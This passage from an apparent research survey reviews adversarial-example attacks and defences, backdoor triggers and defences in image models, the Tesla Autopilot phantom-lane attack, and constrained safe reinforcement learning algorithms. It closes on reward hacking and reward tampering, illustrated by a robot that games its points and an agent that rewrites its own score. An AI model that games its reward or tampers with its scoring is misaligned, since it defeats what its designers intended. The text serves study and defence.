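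The weakness is in the columns for the known classifier. Liao and colleagues called these tests white-box attacks, but they conceded in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name, because the attacker knew the classifier but not the denoiser in front of it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then treated the denoiser and classifier as a single network and attacked them together with a standard iterative method. Accuracy fell to 0% with a perturbation budget of 4, the smallest used in the contest. They could also always make the system output any label they chose.

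Athalye and Carlini argue that protection against an attacker who does not know about the defence is of little use, since any serious attacker would consider that one might be present. They broke Pixel Deflection, another defence from the same conference, in much the same way. They also say that many papers of the time tested only unaware attackers, so this failing was not particularly Chinese. Kurakin and colleagues accept that denoising fails once the attacker knows about it, but think it can still help in practice when the attacker does not. Even against unaware attackers, the defence's worst-case score in the contest suggests that its protection was inconsistent.

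### Robustness benchmarks

The same Tsinghua laboratory then built a more systematic test with a researcher from RealAI, the company where Zhang Bo is chief scientist. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 15 attacks against 16 models, most of which had some defence. This time, where a defence hid or scrambled the model's gradients, the team adapted the white-box attacks to get round it.

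Most earlier papers had reported accuracy at one budget. The benchmark instead plots accuracy against the budget, and separately against the number of steps or queries that the attacker uses, because the ranking of two defences can change as these vary. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten categories, a method called TRADES did better than standard adversarial training at small budgets and worse at large ones, so a researcher could have made either method look better by choosing which single budget to report.

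Models trained on altered images were the most robust overall. Under an iterative white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 8, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified no images correctly, while standard adversarial training kept 48.3% accuracy and TRADES kept 56.8%. Both were less accurate on unaltered images, at 87.3% and 84.9% compared with the ordinary model's 92.6%. Defences that added randomness were harder to assess. One kept about 80% accuracy against an attacker who could only query the model and estimate gradients from its outputs, because the randomness made those estimates unreliable, but it kept only 23.5% against the iterative attacker with full access.

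The benchmark also showed that momentum, the group's own earlier invention, helped attacks transfer between models on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger images make it easier for a plain iterative attack to exploit the quirks of a single model, a problem that momentum reduces.

European and American researchers were building benchmarks too. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that grew to include more than 120 models. It ranked them using one fixed set of strong attacks and restricted which kinds of model could enter, because weak testing tends to make defences look better than they are. This made it easier to see which defence was ahead, though the Tsinghua benchmark gave a fuller picture of each one.

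A second large Chinese benchmark, *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), came mainly from researchers at Beihang University in Beijing and at SenseTime, with co-authors at Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and Oxford. It compared 49 well-known network designs, and over 1,200 more from an automated search, on three kinds of disturbance: adversarial noise from deliberate attacks; natural noise, such as corrupted or unusual photographs; and system noise, which comes from small differences in how software decodes or resizes a picture.

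Models that coped well with one kind of disturbance did not always cope with the others. At comparable sizes, convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, did best on natural and system noise. Transformers, a newer design that also underlies language models, did best against attacks. Training on altered images helped Transformers with all three kinds of disturbance. Some small networks did not improve with extra size or data.

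Work on such benchmarks continued after 2022. Researchers from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and RealAI jointly wrote *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

### Attacks on text classifiers and a driver-assistance system

Gradient attacks don't carry over directly to text, because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. Chinese groups therefore treated the problem as a search for substitute words. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2020), Zang, Qi and colleagues, mostly at Tsinghua, used HowNet, a Chinese-built dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units. They replaced words only with others that had the same units, and searched for a combination of replacements that changed the classifier's answer. In *BERT-ATTACK*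 (2020), Li, Ma and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai used a language model to generate substitutes that fitted the surrounding sentence.

A successful attack is harder to define for text than for images. Limiting the change in each pixel to 4 more or less guarantees that a picture still shows the same thing, but no equivalent limit exists for a sentence. A single substitution can change the meaning for human readers, and then a different answer from the classifier may not be a mistake. Researchers have to use human judges or rough measures of similarity to check whether the meaning has changed.

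Tencent Keen Security Lab, a security research team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, tested Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system already in use on public roads. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how altered images could set off the car's automatic wipers when there was no rain. More seriously, a few small marks on the road could make Autopilot detect a lane that did not exist and steer towards oncoming traffic. Making it overlook a real lane was much harder and required conspicuous changes. The lab also took control of the steering through ordinary software flaws, which Tesla had fixed by the time the report appeared. Tesla replied that drivers could take over at any time and should always be ready to do so.

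The phantom lane is one of the clearer links between attacks and accidents, because dirt or worn paint might produce similar marks unintentionally. Still, the lab's background was in hacking cars, and it had already hacked Teslas remotely in 2016 and 2017.

### Backdoor defences

In the simplest backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to a fraction of the training images and changes their labels to one the attacker has chosen. Researchers test a defence by measuring whether it lowers the attack success rate (how often the trigger produces the attacker's label) without reducing accuracy on clean images.

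Chinese groups began working on backdoor defences early. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, counted only seven papers on such defences at nine leading conferences from 2018 to 2020, then 15 in 2021 and 24 in 2022. Two of the best-known Chinese defences date from 2021. Both assume that someone has a model from an untrusted source and a few clean images to repair it with.

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) came from researchers at Xidian University in Xi'an, the Chinese company Ant Group, and universities in Australia and the United States. They start by fine-tuning a copy of the model suspected of having a backdoor, training it a little more on clean images. This copy becomes the "teacher" and the suspect model the "student". At three points in each network, they calculate an attention map, which shows the parts of the picture that the network responds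 to most strongly. They then train the student on the clean images to classify them correctly and to make its attention maps match the teacher's. A network that has learned to respond to a small checkerboard in the corner should gradually stop doing so.

Li and colleagues tested the defence against six attacks, mostly on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the clean training data. The average attack success rate fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone, which they used to make the teacher, left a success rate of 37.4%, and the best earlier method in the comparison left 25.6%. The defence worked less well against one attack, which still succeeded 19.6% of the time. Li and colleagues also adjusted the balance between the method's two aims for each attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could not easily do that, so the averages may somewhat overstate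 how well the defence would work in practice.

A year later, *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from East China Normal University in Shanghai, described the attack success rate remaining after Li and colleagues' defence as "non-negligible". Its method also compares how attention maps at different layers relate to one another. In the most favourable case, the paper reports a reduction in attack success 94.85% better than Li and colleagues'.

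Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, looked for the backdoor inside the network. Wu was a Tsinghua student interning at Peking University, where Wang worked. They applied the idea of an adversarial example to the model's neurons, the small units that make up the network. They changed each neuron's weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by a small proportion, rather than changing pixels, and chose the changes that increased the loss most.

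Models with a backdoor failed much more easily under this treatment than clean ones, and they gave the attacker's label to most of the images they got wrong, although no trigger was present. Wu and Wang's explanation is that the backdoor's neurons are almost inactive on clean images, and that a small perturbation is enough to activate them.

The repair consists of switching off the sensitive neurons. Each neuron gets a mask, *m*, between 0 (off) and 1 (on), and the method looks for masks that minimise

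α · *L*(masked network) + (1 − α) · max *L*(masked network with perturbed neurons)

where *L* is the loss on clean images and "max" means the worst perturbation within a set limit. In this formula α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the step size above. A high α protects normal accuracy and a low one favours removing the backdoor. Neurons whose masks end up below a threshold are switched off. The network in the main experiments has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, which is why a few clean images are enough to choose the masks.

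With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced the attack success rate by 96.4 percentage points on average and accuracy by 1.5 points. Simple fine-tuning with a high learning rate reduced the attack success rate almost as much, by 94.6 points, but lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. The new method's main advantage was therefore that it preserved more of the model's accuracy.

By then there were enough methods that comparing them fairly had become a problem in itself. A group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus led development of BackdoorBench, a shared code library and leaderboard, which began in 2022 with eight attacks and nine defences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (*BackdoorBench*, 2024) expanded it to 20 attacks and 32 defences. They ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, poisoning between 0.1% and 10% of the training images.

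Of the two 2021 defences tested, neuron pruning did fairly well at every level of poisoning against all but a few attacks. With attention distillation, as with other methods based on fine-tuning, attack success first rose and then fell sharply as the share of poisoned images grew. Wu and colleagues studied ordinary fine-tuning to find out why. In one test with 5% of the images poisoned, the model already classified 99% of the clean repair images correctly, so further training on them barely changed it. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly and training changed it more, which suggests that a backdoor can be harder to remove when fewer images are poisoned.

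Most defences also became much weaker on Tiny ImageNet, the largest of the four datasets, with 200 categories. The simplest attack, a visible patch, was easy to remove, but a 2017 attack that blends a faint image into the whole picture remained difficult for most defences. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition (2024)*, by other researchers, used the tool as the basis for 122,236 experiments on 16 defences.

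### Safety work or computer security

One can read this research as AI safety research. Kurakin and colleagues, including the Tsinghua team, warn that similar weaknesses could let someone take control of very powerful AI systems, and call robustness "an important part of the AI safety problem". Toner and Acharya also count work on adversarial examples and backdoors as safety research, alongside work on accidental failures. A classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise has not learned what its designers wanted, even if no attacker exploits it. Zhang Bo drew a similar conclusion when he called for a "third-generation AI" that would be more robust and easier to explain.

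However, most of these papers define their problem around an attacker. The momentum paper refers to security issues, and the defence papers describe malicious trainers and untrusted downloads. The standard for success depends on what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change. The 2016 problem of distributional shift involves no attacker. This difference matters because resisting attacks does not automatically prevent accidents. *RobustART* found that the designs best at resisting attacks were not the best at handling natural noise. It also lists adversarial noise as rare in practice and the other two kinds of noise as common.

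The security interpretation therefore fits most of the evidence better, with *RobustART* as a partial exception. Adversarial examples were already an established subject in the United States, and Chinese groups took it up in the same form, with the same datasets, models and measures, rather than turning an accident problem into a security problem. People later classified this international research programme as AI safety.

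Benchmarks and contests with clear scores probably helped draw Chinese groups to adversarial examples. A group could download ImageNet and several trained models, change one line of an existing attack and show within weeks that the success rate had doubled. The Tsinghua team did not have to argue that its result was important, because the contest had already set the criteria for winning. Research on side effects and scalable oversight had no comparable measures in 2017. Clear scores attracted researchers everywhere, though, so they help explain why Chinese groups chose this area more readily than other safety problems, but not why the groups did so well in it.

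### Backdoor defences in 2025

Backdoor defences still lacked reliable tests in 2025. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used full ImageNet. Few considered an attacker who knows about the defence, the same omission that had made the winning entry of 2017 fail.

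Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, and several defences did much worse on harder datasets and against less visible triggers than the original papers had reported. They write of a "false sense of security". The criticism applies equally to the two Chinese defences of 2021, whose main results came from CIFAR-10 and other datasets of similarly small images. Nearly 60% of all the defences, including those two, try to repair a model after training. Abad and colleagues think researchers have neglected the earlier stages, when a defender can still remove poisoned data or change how the model learns.

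## Algorithms and proofs in safe reinforcement learning

Research on safe reinforcement learning is closer to the 2016 list than most work on adversarial examples, because it usually involves no attacker. It addresses the harm an agent may do while it learns, or afterwards, in pursuit of its reward. The 2016 list called the first of these problems safe exploration. Over the next few years, researchers turned it into a branch of optimisation with a standard mathematical form, and authors at Chinese universities contributed algorithms and proofs.

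### Rewards, costs and budgets

An agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions, often with some randomness. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

*J*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each action and a budget, *d*. If *C*(π) is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way, the problem becomes:

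maximise *J*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. This formulation is older than deep learning, and papers in this area usually cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on it.

Suppose a robot carries boxes and can move fast or slowly. A fast trip has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, a slow trip has a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, and the expected cost per trip must not exceed 0.25. If the robot moves fast with probability *p*, its expected reward is 6 + 4*p* and its expected cost is *p*. The expected reward rises with *p*, so the best policy sets *p* to 0.25, the highest value allowed, and earns an average reward of 7 per trip.

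The usual way to solve larger problems of this kind is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one formula:

*L*(*p*, λ) = 6 + 4*p* − λ(*p* − 0.25)

The multiplier, λ, is the penalty for each unit of cost above the budget. A fast trip earns 4 more than a slow one, so the robot does best by always moving fast when λ is below 4 and always moving slowly when λ is above 4. The two speeds are equally good only at λ = 4, which makes the 25% mixture possible. The multiplier is also the rate at which the reward grows as the budget loosens, so raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.26 would add 0.04 to the reward.

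In a realistic task nobody knows the right value of λ in advance, so a Lagrangian algorithm raises λ when the cost is over budget and lowers it when the cost is under. If λ starts at 0 and changes each round by the cost minus the budget, the robot moves fast for six rounds while λ climbs to 4.5. It then slows down and eventually settles into one fast trip in every four. The long-run average cost meets the budget, but in the first six rounds the robot incurs four times the permitted cost, which is a serious drawback if the cost stands for damage to people or equipment.

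### Constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aimed to keep the agent close to its budget throughout training. Its four authors, who worked at Berkeley and OpenAI, cited the 2016 list on safe exploration and called constraints a "natural way to incorporate safety".

The difficulty is that the surest way to find out whether a new policy is within budget is to run it, and running it may be dangerous. Their algorithm, CPO, therefore estimates the new policy's cost from data that the current policy has already produced. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the action brings than the current policy's average in the same situation, and a cost advantage defined in the same way. In each round, CPO looks for the policy that

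- has the highest average advantage,
- has an estimated cost within the budget, and
- differs from the current policy by no more than a small amount, δ.

The limit on change is necessary because data from the old policy are a good guide only to policies that behave much like it. CPO measures the difference between policies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

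Achiam and colleagues proved that if the algorithm solves this problem exactly, the next policy's cost satisfies

*C*(πₖ₊₁) ≤ *d* + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage in any situation. The guarantee applies to every round, but it is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, for example, the permitted overshoot is about 1,400 times ε. The working version also replaces the exact problem with simpler approximations, and takes a recovery step that only reduces cost if these lead it too far over budget.

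The tests used simulated bodies, including a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the agent earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In another, it collected green apples and avoided red bombs. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept safety violations near the limit during training, while a Lagrangian method often exceeded it or overcorrected. They also tried subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward. When the ant ran in a circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to an enormous number of violations, and with a weight of 5 the agent never learned to earn any reward. The box-carrying robot has a similar threshold at a penalty weight of 4.

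*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed that researchers adopt constrained reinforcement learning as "the main formalism for safe exploration". All three researchers worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei was the first author of the 2016 list. They released a set of test tasks with the paper. In the announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI stressed the need for algorithms that are safe even while they are learning. American researchers had therefore framed safe exploration as constrained reinforcement learning before the Chinese work of 2021 and 2022.

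### CUP: improve, then project

CPO works with a very large matrix at every update, which takes a lot of computation for big neural networks, and it relies on approximations whose errors are hard to assess. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) addressed both problems with an algorithm called CUP, presented in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. They worked at Zhejiang University, Peking University, Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

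CUP splits each update into two steps, as *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) had done before it. The improvement step ignores the budget and maximises

average advantage − α · √(distance from the current policy)

where α sets how strongly the algorithm resists large changes. The projection step then finds the policy closest to this result whose estimated cost, plus a margin for error, is within the budget. For the box-carrying robot, the improvement step might raise the share of fast trips from 20% to 40%, and the projection step would bring it back to 25% or slightly less. CUP carries out the projection with a Lagrange multiplier and ordinary gradient steps, so it doesn't need the large matrix.

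The theoretical contribution is a more general version of the bounds behind CPO that covers generalised advantage estimation, a popular way to steady noisy estimates of advantage. Earlier safe algorithms had used this method without a proof. Yang and colleagues showed that after each update the cost is at most the budget plus an error term. The error shrinks to zero only as two of the algorithm's settings do, so they call the guarantee "asymptotic", meaning that it ensures safety in the limit but not in any particular round. For most settings of the advantage estimator, the error term also grows with the number of possible states. The simulated robots in the experiments move continuously and have infinitely many states, so the theorem gives no useful bound for them.

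The experimental evidence is stronger. The table gives average reward over the last 500 rounds of training, with average cost in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian combines a common training algorithm with an adjustable multiplier. FOCOPS, a 2020 method, also uses only ordinary gradients.

| Task | Cost limit | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1,030 (120.8) | 1,012 (112.5) | 1,663 (101.3) | 1,744 (99.1) |
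| Hopper | 83 | 876 (76.6) | 1,010 (83.3) | 1,688 (102.3) | 2,026 (80.0) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 18.8 (42.1) | 35.6 (54.9) | 28.2 (26.5) | 33.4 (23.3) |
| Humanoid | 20 | 327 (26.1) | 322 (22.9) | 543 (20.0) | 1,067 (19.9) |
| Humanoid in a circle | 50 | 238 (43.6) | 243 (41.2) | 713 (47.7) | 769 (48.2) |

CUP's average cost was within the limit in all five tasks. Its reward was the highest in every task except Swimmer, where the methods with higher rewards had costs at least twice the limit. Its lead over FOCOPS on the last task is small compared with the variation between runs. These are averages from the end of training, so they don't show how much cost the agents incurred earlier in training.

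### P3O: a penalty only above the budget

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the simplest idea, a penalty, and changed when it applies. They were at Tsinghua's Shenzhen school, Peking University and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD. Their algorithm, P3O, minimises

(loss on reward) + κ · max(0, estimated cost − budget)

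where κ is the penalty weight. An ordinary penalty charges the agent for every unit of cost, but P3O charges nothing until the agent exceeds its budget. For the box-carrying robot, this makes the choice of weight much less delicate:

| Penalty weight | Ordinary penalty | P3O's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always fast, earns 10 | always fast, earns 10 |
| 5 | always slow, earns 6 | fast 25% of the time, earns 7 |
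| 20 | always slow, earns 6 | fast 25% of the time, earns 7 |

Zhang and colleagues proved that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier, which is 4 for the robot. Strictly, κ should be a little larger, because at exactly 4 the robot does equally well by always moving fast. The proof also assumes that the best permitted policy minimises the Lagrangian. This holds for well-behaved problems, but neural network training is generally not well-behaved.

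A second theorem gives a reason not to make κ too large. Like CPO, P3O works with data from the old policy, and the resulting error can grow in proportion to κ, to the number of constraints and to the square root of the distance between the old and new policies. P3O therefore keeps each update small by clipping, which removes the incentive to make any action much more or less likely in one round. The authors found that rescaling the advantages let them use one fixed κ for different tasks.

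The P3O experiments reused the two CPO tasks. For the ant in a circle, with a cost limit of 50, P3O achieved a reward of 253.9 at a cost of 46.2. FOCOPS achieved 232.1 and PPO-Lagrangian 189.8, both with costs well under the limit, while CPO achieved 214.5 but exceeded it. In the apple-gathering task, P3O's reward was 4.57, compared with 3.49 for the next-best method. Its average cost there was 0.51 against a limit of 0.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

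Another test had separate limits for two kinds of obstacle, flat hazards and solid pillars. Agents trained with only one of the limits broke the other. An agent trained with both limits met them by the end of training but earned a lower reward. This matters for real machines because they can usually do harm in more than one way.

The CUP and P3O papers don't show which algorithm is better, because neither paper includes the other's algorithm in its table of results. This is a little surprising, since Long Yang and Linrui Zhang co-wrote both papers.

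### MACPO: several agents

An action that is safe for one agent may be dangerous in combination with another agent's action. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give the example of two cars that both enter an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. They describe such situations as a constrained Markov game. All agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and budgets:

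maximise *J*(π¹, …, πⁿ) subject to *C*ⁱ(π¹, …, πⁿ) ≤ *d*ⁱ for every agent *i*

An agent's immediate cost depends only on the situation and its own action. Other agents affect its later costs by changing the situation. For example, a car that runs a red light can cause a jam that becomes dangerous for everyone.

In MACPO, the agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, because improvements that look good separately could cancel out if all agents changed at once. Two warehouse robots, for example, might both decide to fetch the same box. Each agent estimates its gain in reward using the new policies of the agents that have already updated. It must also keep its own estimated cost within a limit, which is lowered to allow for the changes earlier agents have made. MACPO combines CPO with an existing method for training several agents in turn.

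The main theorem guarantees that the shared reward never falls from one round to the next and that every agent stays within its budgets in every round. This is stronger than the asymptotic guarantee for CUP, but it depends on conditions that a practical system can't meet. The algorithm needs the exact advantage of every action in every situation, and it must control the largest change in policy over all situations. Since the theorem covers every round, the agents must also start with a safe joint policy. The working version estimates the advantages from samples and controls the average change in policy instead of the largest, and in the experiments the agents started from unsafe policies.

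No public tests for safe multi-agent learning existed, so Gu and colleagues built two sets of them from existing robot simulators. The agents are programs that mostly control parts of a single body. In some tasks, for instance, each agent controls some of the joints of a simulated ant or cheetah, and together they must keep it away from dangerous areas. In another, they use two robot arms to fit a peg into a hole.

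MACPO and a simpler Lagrangian variant soon reduced costs to zero or nearly zero. The three baselines, IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, had much higher costs, but none of them takes cost into account, so the comparison mainly shows that the constraints work. The paper discusses two earlier safe multi-agent methods but does not test against them. Lowering costs also meant giving up some reward, since neither new method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task. The Lagrangian variant generally earned more than MACPO but was less steady early in training.

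MACPO also shows how hard it can be to assign a paper to a country. Four of its nine authors were at Chinese institutions, with one at Peking University, one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and two at ShanghaiTech University. The other five were at the Technical University of Munich, Oxford and University College London. The two lead authors were in Munich and Oxford, but the last and corresponding author, Yaodong Yang, was at Peking University. Counting every author's country would credit the paper to China, Germany and Britain, while counting only the first author would leave China out and counting only the last would credit China alone.

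### Reachability and the safety of every moment

CPO, CUP, P3O and MACPO all limit an expected total cost. The box-carrying robot stays within its cost limit even though it takes the costly action on one trip in four, and if that cost is a collision, few people would call the robot safe. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) raised this objection from a vehicle engineering standpoint in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Most of them worked at Tsinghua, three at its School of Vehicle and Mobility. They point out that a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average. They also object that engineers have to choose the cost limit by intuition, and that the right limit varies from task to task.

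Their alternative comes from control theory. A function *h*(*s*) describes how close the situation *s* is to breaking a rule, and it is positive when the situation breaks the rule. The method then looks at the worst value that the policy will ever produce from a given starting point:

*V*(*s*) = max over all future steps of *h*(*s*ₜ)

If *h* takes the values −3, −1 and +2 on a short journey, its average is below zero, but *V* is 2, so the journey is unsafe. The learning rule uses the fact that the worst value from now on is either the present value or the worst value from the next step on:

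*V*(*s*) = max{*h*(*s*), *V*(*s*′)}

where *s*′ is the next situation.

This distinguishes situations that are safe now from those that can stay safe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent a collision. Yu and colleagues call the situations from which some policy can avoid all future violations the largest feasible set. Their algorithm, RCRL, maximises reward subject to *V*(*s*) ≤ 0 for every starting situation in that set. Outside the set, it tries to minimise the worst violation. It learns a different multiplier for each situation rather than one for the whole problem.

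Yu and colleagues proved that the algorithm almost surely converges to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that small changes can't improve. They assumed a finite number of situations and actions, at least one policy that meets the constraints, smooth functions, and learning rates that fall on a set schedule. In their model, an action also always has the same result in the same situation. They acknowledge that these conditions may be "strict and ideal", and most of their experiments don't meet them.

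They first tested RCRL on a simple moving object for which they could calculate the largest feasible set by other means, and the learned set matched it closely. They then tested it on a simulated drone that was meant to follow a circular path whose top and bottom lay outside the permitted heights. RCRL learned to follow the circle as far as the limits allowed, without violations. A method based on control barrier functions, an older technique from control theory, was also safe but only moved the drone from side to side. A Lagrangian method followed the circle more closely but broke the limits. In Safety Gym, where simulated robots had to rely on sensors, RCRL had the best record on violations and earned about as much reward as the other methods, or more.

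However, these results describe the agent after training. Yu and colleagues say that RCRL commits more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set, and that safety during learning matters for real applications. The method therefore doesn't solve safe exploration as the 2016 list posed it, though it does solve a problem that vehicle engineers recognise.

The group continued this work in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue that most existing kinds of constraint are special cases of one general idea, a function that shows whether an agent can stay safe indefinitely. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wachi, Shen and Sui also saw a need to organise the field, which they say is hard to understand because constraints vary and there is a lack of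 research on how they relate. Sui was at Tsinghua and the other two were in Japan. In the international literature, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods like RCRL, presents RCRL's form of the problem as part of a move towards learning the largest feasible set.

### How the field defined safety

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) shows how some of these algorithms' developers understood their subject. Four of the review's eight authors had also worked on MACPO, and Long Yang had worked on CUP and P3O. Much of this work came from a small, connected group, so the papers are not independent evidence of interest in safety across Chinese universities.

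The review begins with five meanings of safety. Two are general, defining safety as protection from harm or as the control of known dangers to an acceptable level. The other three concern agents. An agent may count as safe if it never enters a situation that people have labelled unsafe, if it acts and reasons in line with human desires, or if it can always return to any situation it has visited, so that its mistakes are reversible.

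These meanings lead to quite different research. Reversibility is close to the aim of Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to prevent exploratory actions with "negative or irrecoverable consequences". Accordance with human desires is close to value alignment. But the review's mathematical model of safe reinforcement learning is a constrained Markov decision process, in which safety means keeping costs within limits.

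It then organises the field around five questions, labelled "2H3W": how to find a safe policy, how much training data this takes, what applications exist, what benchmarks researchers can use, and what challenges remain. Whether the stated cost captures what people care about comes up among the challenges, not as a separate question.

The review's treatment of *AI Safety Gridworlds* illustrates the change. DeepMind built these test worlds with a second score hidden from the agent, but the review describes them as benchmarks in which an agent incurs a cost for touching water or for taking a forbidden shortcut while a supervisor is present. A designer who gives the agent that cost as a signal has already told it what was missing from the reward.

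Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that little of the research had reached real machines. They write that most applications are simulations that do not take safety into account, and that industry has no standard for deploying reinforcement learning. Their section on driving describes methods for keeping to a lane, changing lanes and crossing junctions, but they conclude that safe reinforcement learning still can't guarantee safety in complex traffic, especially with several moving obstacles whose behaviour is uncertain.

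### Who writes the cost

Safe exploration has come to mean keeping within limits on a cost that someone has already specified. A constrained algorithm can keep the 2016 list's mopping robot away from electrical sockets if someone has thought of sockets and assigned a cost to touching them. Otherwise, the robot may still discover the danger by accident, while its recorded cost stays at zero.

The theorems can't reveal a mistake in that cost. Suppose the designer of the box-carrying robot records a cost of 1 for a fast trip, but the real harm is 2. The best policy is still to move fast a quarter of the time, which meets the budget of 0.25 exactly but causes real harm of 0.5, twice what the designer meant to allow. Better optimisation doesn't help, because the policy is already optimal for the recorded cost.

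The review raises this issue under the heading of human-compatible safety. It notes that current algorithms "rely on humans to state the objectives of safety", and that people underestimate the consequences of stating them wrongly, whether by accident or on purpose. Its example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which pranksters taught to make racist remarks. The review also notes that several people may help train one agent and want different things from it.

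Engineers can reasonably reply that in many applications people already know the main dangers and can measure them. A car must keep its distance, a drone must stay within a range of heights, and a robot arm must not exceed a certain force. A separate limit for each is easier to choose and check than a single reward that tries to balance everything, as Achiam and colleagues argued in 2017. A safety inspector can understand a maximum force, but a penalty weight of 5 has no meaning outside a particular simulation. Any safe learning system must also be able to stay within its limits, whoever writes them, and the many violations in these experiments show that this is difficult even when the limits are correct.

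This reply is convincing for known hazards, which probably account for much of the risk in factories and on roads. It is much weaker for a general-purpose agent, whose designers can't list in advance everything it might damage. One possible solution is to learn the cost function from people's judgments instead of writing it by hand. Researchers at Peking University later did this for language models with a method called Safe RLHF. The designer no longer has to foresee every danger, but someone still has to decide whose judgments to use and what to do when they conflict.

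## Studies of reward hacking, reward learning and value alignment

A reward function can be wrong in the same way as a cost function. Suppose an engineer gives a cleaning robot one point for every item it puts in the bin. There are 20 items on the floor, and the robot picks up one a minute for up to an hour. It earns 20 points if it cleans the room once and stops, but it can earn 60 if it tips out the bin every time the floor is clear and collects the same items three times.

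| Behaviour | Points | Minutes with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then stop | 20 | 40 |
| Clean, tip out the bin and collect again, twice | 60 | 0 |

This is reward hacking, in which the robot scores well on the reward as written but fails to do what the engineer wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which the agent maximises, with a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. The points in the example are hackable, since tipping out the bin adds 40 points and removes 40 minutes of clean floor. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including partly random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

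*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes this kind of fault, reward gaming, from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that calculates the reward. The cleaning robot would be tampering if it changed the number stored in its points counter. The video game Super Mario World lets players run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the line between a bad scoring rule and a badly secured environment is often blurred, because the two together define the task.

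The engineer could take away a point for every item that leaves the bin. The robot would then lose 40 points for tipping the bin out twice, and both behaviours would earn 20. But the engineer has to think of this trick in advance, and the robot might still find another, such as tearing one newspaper into 30 pieces.

### Learning the reward from people

Reward learning is meant to remove the fault by replacing the engineer's formula with a model of what people want. In one common version, people watch pairs of short recordings and choose the better one in each pair. A program then trains a reward model to give the preferred recordings higher scores. People would presumably reject a recording of a robot emptying its bin onto the floor, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

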